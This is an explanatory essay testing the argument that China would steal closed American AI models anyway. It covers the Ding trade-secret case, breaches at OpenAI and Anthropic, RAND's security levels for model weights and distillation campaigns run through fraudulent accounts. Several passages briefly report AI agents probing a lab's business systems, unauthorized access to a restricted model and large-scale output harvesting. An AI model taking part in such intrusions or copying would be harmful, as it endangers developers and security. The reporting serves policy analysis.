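# "China will steal it anyway": Marc Andreessen's argument against restricting open-weight AI

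## What Andreessen and his firm argued

"China will steal it anyway" is shorthand for an argument against legal limits on open-weight AI models, which anyone may download and run. According to the argument, American AI companies guard their work so badly that China can copy whatever they keep secret, so a rule against publishing models would keep nothing from China and would only hold Americans back. The claim about theft comes from a March 2024 post on X by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The claim about holding Americans back comes from lobbying by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investment firm he founded with Ben Horowitz. The full argument is largely a combination of the two, and a reader has to add parts that neither man has put forward.

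### Open weights and the inquiry in Washington

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights by running text and other data through the model and adjusting them until the outputs are good. Training is the expensive part. Anyone with the finished file and enough chips can run the model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file. Anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, "including for cyber attacks or other malign purposes" (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send in questions, so it can refuse a request or cut a customer off. Publication is hard to undo. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights and signed by a16z, concedes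 that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

Most people in this dispute borrow the term "open source" from ordinary software, where it means publishing the code that programmers write. An AI model's code and weights are separate, and a company can lose one without losing the other.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study powerful models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. Axios reported that officials feared bad actors could obtain such models. In NTIA's view, open weights let small companies, researchers and nonprofits build on earlier work, but might also raise the scale and likelihood of harm. In February 2024 it asked for public comment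 by 27 March, and it received 332 replies.

The order did not forbid anyone to publish a model, but smaller companies and researchers worried that it was a first step. Horowitz, who went to Washington to lobby for startups, told Axios that parts of it, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to keep out their rivals. He also thought one of its reporting requirements, which depended on the amount of computation used in training, was too difficult to enforce. The inquiry was still under way in early March. It ended in July 2024 with a call for the government to monitor the risks, as Axios (2024) reported.

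### The exchange of March 2024

The quarrel started when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, sued the company, in part because it had stopped making its work open. On 2 March Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early backer of OpenAI, called the suit "a massive distraction". Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", as quoted in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024). Khosla thought AI was more serious for national security than the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, because he believed the United States was in an economic and technological war with China that it had to win.

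Andreessen's reply, on 3 March, granted the comparison for the sake of discussion. If AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943, and the specific danger is the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of American AI, he argued, one would expect OpenAI to have the security of a wartime weapons program, with strict background checks and clearances for staff, "constant internal surveillance" of their work, and fortified buildings under armed guard day and night. Instead, he wrote, it has "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". China could get in by ordinary industrial espionage, such as bribing the cleaning crew to stick USB devices into laptops. In the line people remember, he wrote, "My own assumption is that all such American AI labs are fully penetrated". He supposed that China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security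 equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports his conclusion that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized".

Andreessen's post was an attempt at a reductio ad absurdum. He accepted Khosla's comparison of AI to the bomb for the sake of argument, then concluded that the government would have to seize OpenAI. Khosla did not want that, so he should stop making the comparison. In a follow-up, Andreessen wrote, "Of course every part of this is absurd", and began a list of reasons: AI "isn't nukes, it's math"; companies of any size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to pursue it; and the government should not nationalize AI companies. According to Hetzner, Andreessen clarified that he did not want the government to intervene. His targets were OpenAI's turn toward closed development and people like Khosla, whom he called "AI authoritarians".

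Andreessen seems to have believed that security was poor, though Confino reads the post as more of a thought exercise than an argument. Andreessen's follow-up opens with objections to the atomic comparison and to nationalization, and five weeks earlier he had told a very similar story, in earnest, about janitors and USB sticks. His claim about nightly downloads has less support. He called it an assumption and named no incident, source or stolen file. He also wrote of "research and code" and did not mention weights, which China would need to run an American model as it stands.

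Nobody in the exchange defended the labs' security. Musk replied that it would "certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP". Khosla agreed that the leading labs needed better protection, and wanted the government both to provide "national cyber help and protection" and to require such protection of every state-of-the-art developer. He could therefore accept everything Andreessen said about the labs' weak security and still reject the reductio, because the government could impose ordinary security regulation instead of nationalizing the labs or leaving them as they were.

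Both investors had money at stake. Khosla Ventures had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. Garfinkle (2024), in *Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla are tussling over a future*, notes that a16z also held OpenAI shares, which it had bought from existing shareholders, and is somewhat puzzled that the quarrel was so fierce. OpenAI was then worth $86 billion. The two firms' interests differed outside OpenAI. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a later a16z submission to the government, describes the firm as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". Limits on open weights might well have raised the value of both firms' OpenAI shares, but they would have hurt other companies in a16z's portfolio.

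### Theft in the firm's other arguments

The earlier story about janitors comes from Andreessen's conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded before an audience in Washington on 30 January 2024 and released in March as Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024). Cowen asked why open-source AI mattered for national security, and Andreessen answered by comparing two ways to secure software. One is to hide the source code so that attackers cannot study it for flaws. Andreessen argued that the flaws remain, and that anyone who gets the code then has "a complete index of all the problems". He said getting it is easy: "You hire the janitorial staff to stick a USB stick into a machine" in the middle of the night. He thought it better to publish the code, design it to be safe even when an attacker can read it, and let many people look for mistakes.

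Here Andreessen used the ease of theft to argue that secrecy is a poor way to protect a system's users, not that it fails to keep the system from China, as the shorthand suggests. The argument is familiar from ordinary software, but it applies only partly to model weights, because whoever takes the weights has the working product, flaws included. When the talk turned to China, he treated theft as a side issue. One could "quibble about the level of invention versus fast follow" and about China's acquisition of intellectual property, he said, but either way China was moving fast, with a great many researchers and a lot of state support. By that account, China would be a serious rival even if it stole nothing.

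Before the March post, the firm's formal case rested on rivalry with China. Andreessen had already noticed that the subject was effective in Washington, where he said bringing up China's plans for AI makes for "a completely different conversation" (Mollman, 2023). In December 2023, Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, submitted a written statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (Casado, 2023), to a Senate forum on AI risk. It gives three reasons against prohibiting or inhibiting open-source AI: outsiders find and repair flaws in open code; a few large corporations would otherwise dictate the future of AI; and academics without the money to train large models need open ones to study. Casado also argues that licensing and calls for restraint would let incumbents push out startups, slow the United States down and give China an advantage in cybersecurity, intelligence and war.

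Casado's statement doesn't mention theft, which would have fitted awkwardly with his argument. He writes that the United States "currently holds a distinct edge over China" and wants to protect it. If China were downloading all American research every night, that edge would be hard to explain, unless stolen research is much less useful than it sounds or becomes outdated very quickly. Either explanation would support Casado's case for moving fast but weaken the claim that secrecy achieves nothing.

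Other a16z texts make arguments similar to Casado's. An op-ed that a16z placed in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 says that the United States must keep China from dominating AI by innovating, "not by enacting onerous regulations". It accuses large companies of using safety as a pretext for suppressing open-source competitors, but does not mention Chinese espionage. The firm's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, makes the point about academic research in much the same words as Casado. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes the firm's comment to the NTIA in two sentences. They list innovation, lower barriers to entry, protection against bias and the benefit of collective expertise, along with a warning about AI companies that want to insulate themselves from competition.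 They do not mention theft, though such a short summary would not include everything.

Horowitz later linked secrecy to policy in a talk summarized by Columbia Business School. He dismissed the idea that secrecy could secure the American lead, arguing that even the Manhattan Project had failed to keep out spies and that clamping down on AI research today would only slow innovation at home. The school quotes him directly on openness ("We're an open society, which means everybody can contribute") but paraphrases his remarks on secrecy, which are the closest either founder comes to making the whole argument.

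A sharper version appears in the firm's description of a podcast episode, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026). It says that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals "that keeping secrets was always a ...", and that American policy locked innovation behind walls and left the field to Chinese open models. The description is promotional copy, not a quotation from Horowitz. It cites no employee who passed anything to China, and nationality is not evidence that anyone did. Horowitz himself, in an interview with Fortune (2025), spoke of "many Chinese nationals in the U.S. who are helping our companies".

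By the summer of 2026 the threatened restriction had changed. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) describes reports that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The open letter that a16z signed that July keeps a trace of the old argument in its remark that closed models "can be breached", but it does not mention China or theft by a foreign state. The claim that China would steal American models anyway would not have helped much against a ban on using Chinese models, because such a ban is not an attempt to keep American models from China.

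### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument against restricting American open-weight models runs as follows:

1. China can take closed models from the American companies that develop them.
2. A model that China has taken serves it as well as one that an American company has published.
3. Restrictions on open weights therefore deny China nothing, and burden only Americans.
4. So the government should not restrict open weights.

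Andreessen states as an assumption that China is already taking everything, all the time, which is close to the first step but stronger. He says this about research and code, however, so the reader has to extend it to weights. Neither he nor Horowitz states the second step, so the reader has to supply it. They and their colleagues state only half of the third. Casado and the op-ed argue that restrictions would burden Americans, and according to the Columbia summary, Horowitz said that a clampdown would only slow domestic innovation. The other half, that restrictions would deny China nothing, follows only if the second step is true. The fourth step is the firm's settled position, which it defends mostly on grounds unrelated to theft.

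The third step is true only if the theft is as fast and complete as "nightly" implies. If China needed a year to steal a model, or got one lab's model and missed another's, a restriction would still delay China somewhat. The fourth step follows from the third only if keeping models from China is the only good a restriction could do, and the list doesn't include that premise. Officials in 2023 were worried about bad actors in general. A criminal group with no intelligence service behind it may be unable to plant someone on OpenAI's cleaning crew, but it can download a published file like anyone else.

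## Whether China can steal closed models

The argument starts with the claim that China can steal closed models from the American companies that develop them. A spy inside such a company might go after the weights, the code that trains and runs the model, or algorithmic secrets, which are the staff's unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models well. A thief with only the code or the secrets must still get chips and data and train the model. The known incidents at the big American labs mostly involve code and secrets, not weights.

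### The engineer who copied Google's designs

On 5 March 2024, two days after Andreessen's post, a grand jury in San Francisco indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, for stealing trade secrets. Ding, a Chinese national, had joined Google in 2019 to work on software that helps AI programs run efficiently on graphics chips (GPUs), so he had permission to read much of what he took.

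According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Ding uploaded more than 500 files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He pasted text from the originals into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him escape immediate detection. The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training large models. In the terms used here, they were algorithmic secrets and hardware designs. Neither the indictment nor the later verdict mentions model weights.

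Soon after the uploads began, the head of a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. He spent five months of that period in China, and according to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the door of his American office to make it seem that he was at work.

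In December 2023 Google detected that Ding had uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier 500 files. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Google's security staff searched his network history only after learning, on 29 December, that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. The search turned up the previous year's uploads. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

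According to prosecutors, Google had guards, cameras, restricted floors, two-factor logins, software that logged file transfers, and automatic limits on network access from China at the time, so "Swiss cheese" is a poor description of its defenses. Still, an employee with legitimate access and a note-taking program went unnoticed for more than eighteen months. He was an amateur, and a trained agent in the same job could presumably do at least as well. The case is about the best evidence there is for Andreessen's view of how well companies keep their secrets.

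The case is much weaker evidence that China was behind such thefts. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. They had some evidence for the espionage charges. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai and promised to help raise China's computing infrastructure to the international level. The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), three hours of deliberation.

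The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions that August but let the theft convictions stand, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give secrets to any official. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

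On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittals. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the startup incubator that had funded it, and on three related Chinese firms. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Unless the appeals change it, the legal finding is that Ding stole from his employer to start a business.

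### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, the company Andreessen was writing about, had already been hacked when he wrote, though the public did not know. Early in 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This was therefore another theft of algorithmic secrets, or whatever fragments of them employees had posted.

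OpenAI executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 but told nobody outside the company. They reasoned that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right about the hacker, but they did not inform the FBI and no law enforcement agency had the chance to check, so only the company's own belief supports the claim that no state was involved. The New York Times reported the hack in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it, in an article republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

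One OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, drew a conclusion close to Andreessen's. Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programs, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He said the firing was over a leak and called it politically motivated. The company denied that his security concerns had led to it and disputed many of his later claims about its work. His warning carries more weight than the post on X because he had worked inside the company, but he warned only that foreign spies could steal its secrets and did not report that they had.

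Two incidents in October 2026 make it hard to believe that the problem has gone away. In the first, Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, the security startup Cathedral pointed its AI agents at Anthropic and within 12 hours had a way into the company's business systems through other firms' software. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, said that no weights or source code were exposed, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. The agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. No state was involved, and the public learned of the intrusion because Cathedral announced it. It was a rough outside test of one lab's office systems, but the 2023 hacker found OpenAI's secrets in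 office messages.

The second incident resembles Andreessen's story about USB sticks, though the suspect was an engineer, not a cleaner. On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference-room television. The company added a camera, identified an employee, and called the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes him as a 35-year-old Saudi national and notes that the complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings. Prosecutors have not named a foreign government. OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, he was trying to record conversations, which can contain algorithmic secrets.

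Outsiders can also gain use of a closed model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum was reportedly using Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, from the day its limited release was announced (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026)). This looks like the same episode that Anthropic later described in a safety report, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the model after Anthropic cut off their access.

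### Why weights are harder to carry off

The incidents have a pattern, and part of the explanation is physical. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, but suppose that one has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), as the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 does. Stored at 4 bits per number, which is a fairly compact format, the file comes to

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes.

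At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could send out weights of that size in about 3 hours, which fits the overnight theft Andreessen imagined. At 10 megabits per second, it would take 13 days. A computer that answers customers' questions sends out mostly text, which needs little bandwidth, so a lab can cap its outgoing traffic at a low rate without slowing the service. Theft would still be possible under the cap, but the lab would have days instead of hours to notice a steady stream of data going to an unusual destination. A thief who slowed the transfer to be less conspicuous would need even longer.

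The same cap does almost nothing to protect documents. If Ding's 500 files averaged one megabyte each, which is only a guess, all of them would pass through the 10-megabit connection in about seven minutes. Source code is also mostly text and compresses well. An algorithmic secret can be smaller still, and someone who remembers it may not need a connection at all.

USB sticks get around the cap, and some now hold more than 1.4 terabytes. But the stick has to be plugged into a machine that can read the whole file, and an office laptop normally can't. A cleaner could probably get research notes this way. To get the weights, the cleaner would need a laptop whose owner has access to them, a way to use that access unnoticed, and then the same long transfer.

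Much of this reasoning appears in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 study by the American research organization RAND. It draws on interviews with 32 people, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND argues that weights are worth protecting above all because they are the product of expensive chips, data and improvements in method. Whoever steals them needs only the chips to run them and the model's architecture (its basic layout), which might be inferred from the weights. RAND also thinks weights are easier to guard than the architecture, which many researchers and engineers have to know and could reproduce from memory. Few people need to read the full weights, so a lab can have staff work with them through software that prevents copying.

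However, a model that serves customers has to be online all the time, which limits how far a lab can isolate it. RAND also counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to people outside the company, so these leaks are weak evidence of how hard it is to break into a lab that keeps the only copy.

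### Which attackers the labs can stop

RAND's study lists 38 ways to get at weights, ranging from ordinary hacking to bribing staff and tampering with equipment. It sorts attackers into five grades of ability and defines a security level for each. A lab at level 1 can probably keep out amateurs. At level 2 it can stop most professional criminals looking for an easy target, and at level 3 most organized cybercrime groups and ordinary insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the leading state hacking services, and level 5 most operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. Whether China can steal a model therefore depends partly on whether the lab has reached level 4 or 5, and partly on how much China wants the model. According to the study, adequate protection would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

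Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it put into effect in May 2025, aims to protect model weights well against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. Anthropic has said that the standard does not cover state programs that target the company specifically, for example by recruiting an employee as a spy. Those programs are the attackers that matter to Andreessen's argument.

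In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure "was growing faster than our defenses", partly because its newest model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone has approved it, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Blocking traffic by default is a stricter version of the cap in the example above. Anthropic reported these changes itself, and it does not claim in that document that it could now withstand an attack by a determined state. The Cathedral intrusion came about half a year after this effort began.

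*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than model weights. It applied RAND's earlier method to these secrets and found 44 routes of attack. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. RAND adds that the problem "is not intractable" and that ordinary good practice already helps. A lab might need isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, strict separation between teams, and limits on remote work, travel and communication to keep its secrets from highly capable states. Some of these measures could require government help and years of preparation.

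Apart from the armed guards, this is roughly the wartime weapons program Andreessen described to mock the idea. He was right that a lab serious about keeping its research from China would look very different from OpenAI in 2024, but wrong to treat the whole picture as absurd, because RAND's researchers have worked out what most of it would involve. Some steps are still awkward. Federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from refusing to hire people because of their nationality, and Matt Knight, then its head of security, told The New York Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and that this came "with some risks".

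### How much of "fully penetrated" the evidence supports

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by China, but that is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. Despite its monitoring, Google found most of Ding's copying only after learning about his other job, and Ding was not a professional spy. A competent intelligence service would leave fewer traces, and a company that found them would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

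The government's silence about stolen weights is a little more informative. The Justice Department pursued an espionage case against Ding on evidence that the judge found insufficient, and the State Department then imposed sanctions over the same theft. The White House has publicly accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training on their outputs and requires no break-in (The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). Officials this willing to accuse China would have strong reasons to publicize a theft of weights if they could prove one, though they might stay quiet to avoid revealing how they knew. The odds of theft are therefore probably somewhat lower than Andreessen assumed, but still well above zero.

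His sentence makes several claims, and some are better supported than others. Ding's files and the 2023 intrusion are good evidence that the labs' research leaks. RAND's analysis and what Anthropic left out of its own standard make it likely that a leading state could get more if it tried hard. The evidence doesn't show that China is inside all the American labs, that it has everything, or that it gets a fresh copy each night. Prosecutors have so far failed to prove a link to the Chinese state in the one case where they tried.

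The first step of the argument requires only that China can take closed models. It can probably steal their weights if it makes the effort a priority and accepts that it may fail. But this ability is more limited than it sounds, because labs replace their best models every few months. A spy who gets one model's weights out over 13 days has to repeat the theft to get the next model's, and the lab may have noticed the first theft.

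## Whether a stolen model serves China as well as a published one

Even if China can steal closed models, the argument also depends on a second claim, that a stolen model serves China as well as one that an American company has published. This claim has some merit, because a copied file of weights is identical to the original. A spy who delivered the file on the day training ended would give China everything it could get by downloading a published copy. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner says that such a thief doesn't need a world-class team, months of research, or tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for training. Toner, who leads a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, adds that the thief can modify the model and build on it.

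Publishing a model gives all this to anyone, with no need for espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They adapted it to gather and process intelligence, and described the work in an academic paper. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them. Meta responded that one outdated version of an American model was irrelevant given China's own investment in AI.

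Meta had a point, since the model had only 13 billion parameters and was well behind the frontier. The report does not show that the army gained anything useful in the field, but it does show how little effort it takes to obtain a published model. Chinese companies may have gained more. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, notes that leading Chinese labs had used Llama's architecture and training process to build models of similar performance. The army has since had Chinese models to work with. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of army contracts for systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

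A state that had stolen a model would have to be more careful than the ChatBIT team. If it gave the weights to every Chinese startup, someone would probably talk, or the model's answers would reveal the theft. It would more likely keep the model within a few agencies, though no confirmed case exists to test this.

| | Publication | Theft of weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None, if the developer publishes at once | Until a theft succeeds | Until the model goes on sale, plus time to collect answers and train |
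| What the taker gets | The whole model | The whole model | Some of its abilities, in another model |
| Who benefits | Anyone with enough chips | The thief and those it trusts | The company that does it, and everyone else if it publishes the result |
| Risk of detection | None, since downloading is allowed | Considerable, because the file is so large | High in bulk, but a banned account is easy to replace |
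| Later versions | Only if the developer publishes them | Another theft, or lasting access | Available when they go on sale |

### How much time secrecy buys

Critics can reply to Andreessen that stealing a model is uncertain and expensive, while anyone can download a published one for free. His defenders can answer that China, the state Washington fears most, is also the most likely to steal a model. A lab at a middle level of RAND's security scale might keep out criminals but not Chinese intelligence, so secrecy would work best against the people who worry Washington least. That is a fair answer, but China might still fail to steal the model, and would need time even if it succeeded.

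Suppose, purely for illustration, that China has a 60% chance of stealing a new model two months after training ends. If it fails, it needs eight months to match the model through its own work. On average, secrecy then delays China by

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 months.

Publishing the model on the day training ends would delay China by nothing. In general, if *p* is the chance of theft, *t* the time theft takes and *L* the time China needs to catch up without it, then

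average delay = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

The delay is close to zero only if theft is nearly certain and nearly immediate, or if *L* is close to zero. If the chance of theft rises to 90%, the delay is still 2.6 months. If theft is certain but takes two months, the delay is two months. The argument requires something roughly like "nightly downloads", which would make *p* equal to 1 and *t* a single day.

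The eight months in the example are close to current estimates. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. With the same 60% chance of theft, secrecy would delay China by four months if *L* were seven, and by 2.8 months if it were four.

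These estimates are rough because labs release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the gap depends on whether one compares a model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a smooth curve through them all. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but a difference in scores does not show how long it takes to close.

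The estimates also include the effects of any existing copying. A lag of several months suggests that Chinese companies are not getting every American model overnight. Chinese agencies could be running stolen models in secret, which no public benchmark would reveal, but most of the Chinese industry would still be without them.

If a Chinese lab already has a model as good as the one an American company wants to publish, the lead, *L*, is zero and a restriction delays nobody in China. This is a good argument against restricting that model, but it doesn't depend on theft. Withers suggested a policy that takes this into account by encouraging the spread of American models that are level with China's or slightly ahead and discouraging the spread of the most advanced ones. The value of a delay also depends on what the model can do. A four-month delay could matter a great deal if a model is unusually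 good at finding software flaws, because defenders could use the time to repair them.

### What the atomic spies saved

Andreessen's comparison with the Manhattan Project can also be tested, because Soviet spies did penetrate the project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

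The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence. His dates imply that espionage saved the Soviets about two or three years, cutting the American lead from six or seven years to four. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that espionage had saved them at least 18 months.

Much of the remaining delay came from a shortage of materials. Even with a description of the bomb, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Its leaders also showed the stolen papers to very few scientists, partly to protect their sources, and used the papers largely to check Soviet research.

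The history gives Andreessen some support, since a famously secret project leaked its most important design. But the United States kept a four-year lead even with a "fully penetrated" program, and if spying saved the Soviet Union two years, better security would have extended that lead by about two years. The comparison works best for algorithmic secrets, because a thief who has them must still train a model, much as the Soviet Union still had to make plutonium. Stolen weights are more like a finished bomb that the thief can copy at will, so the atomic case probably understates how serious their theft would be.

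### The leak through the front door

The best-documented leak from closed American models is distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. They had Claude write code, use software tools and grade answers. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, which is good training material.

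When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is the closest thing on record to the nightly downloads Andreessen imagined, and it supports his broader suspicion that closed models leak continuously. However, the companies signed up as customers under false names and collected the model's answers, without bribing a cleaner or breaking into a server. They did not get the weights, or the research and code he was writing about.

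The other large American labs reported similar activity that month. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and used intermediaries to get around its restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. All three accusers sell access to closed models and would benefit from action against cheaper rivals.

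On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, took up the complaint in a memorandum to federal agencies. He accused mostly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He also wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

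Toner had told the Senate much the same thing the day before. A developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation, she said, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of building its own. In one academic project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. The examples improved a model that Alibaba had already trained but did not turn it into a copy of o1.

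In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They wrote that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

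The agencies' word "core" is hard to reconcile with Toner's view that distillation is unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the think tank CNAS, explains that a direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without American models' answers.

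CNAS thinks the effect is large. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and notes that even a third of that would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers thought to have gone into DeepSeek's R1 model. But of the three companies, DeepSeek had under 1% of the exchanges, or between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length, while MiniMax had nearly four-fifths. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of a large effect for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. However, these figures cover only the traffic that Anthropic detected, and the September advisory also accuses DeepSeek of distilling Gemini, GPT and Grok models.

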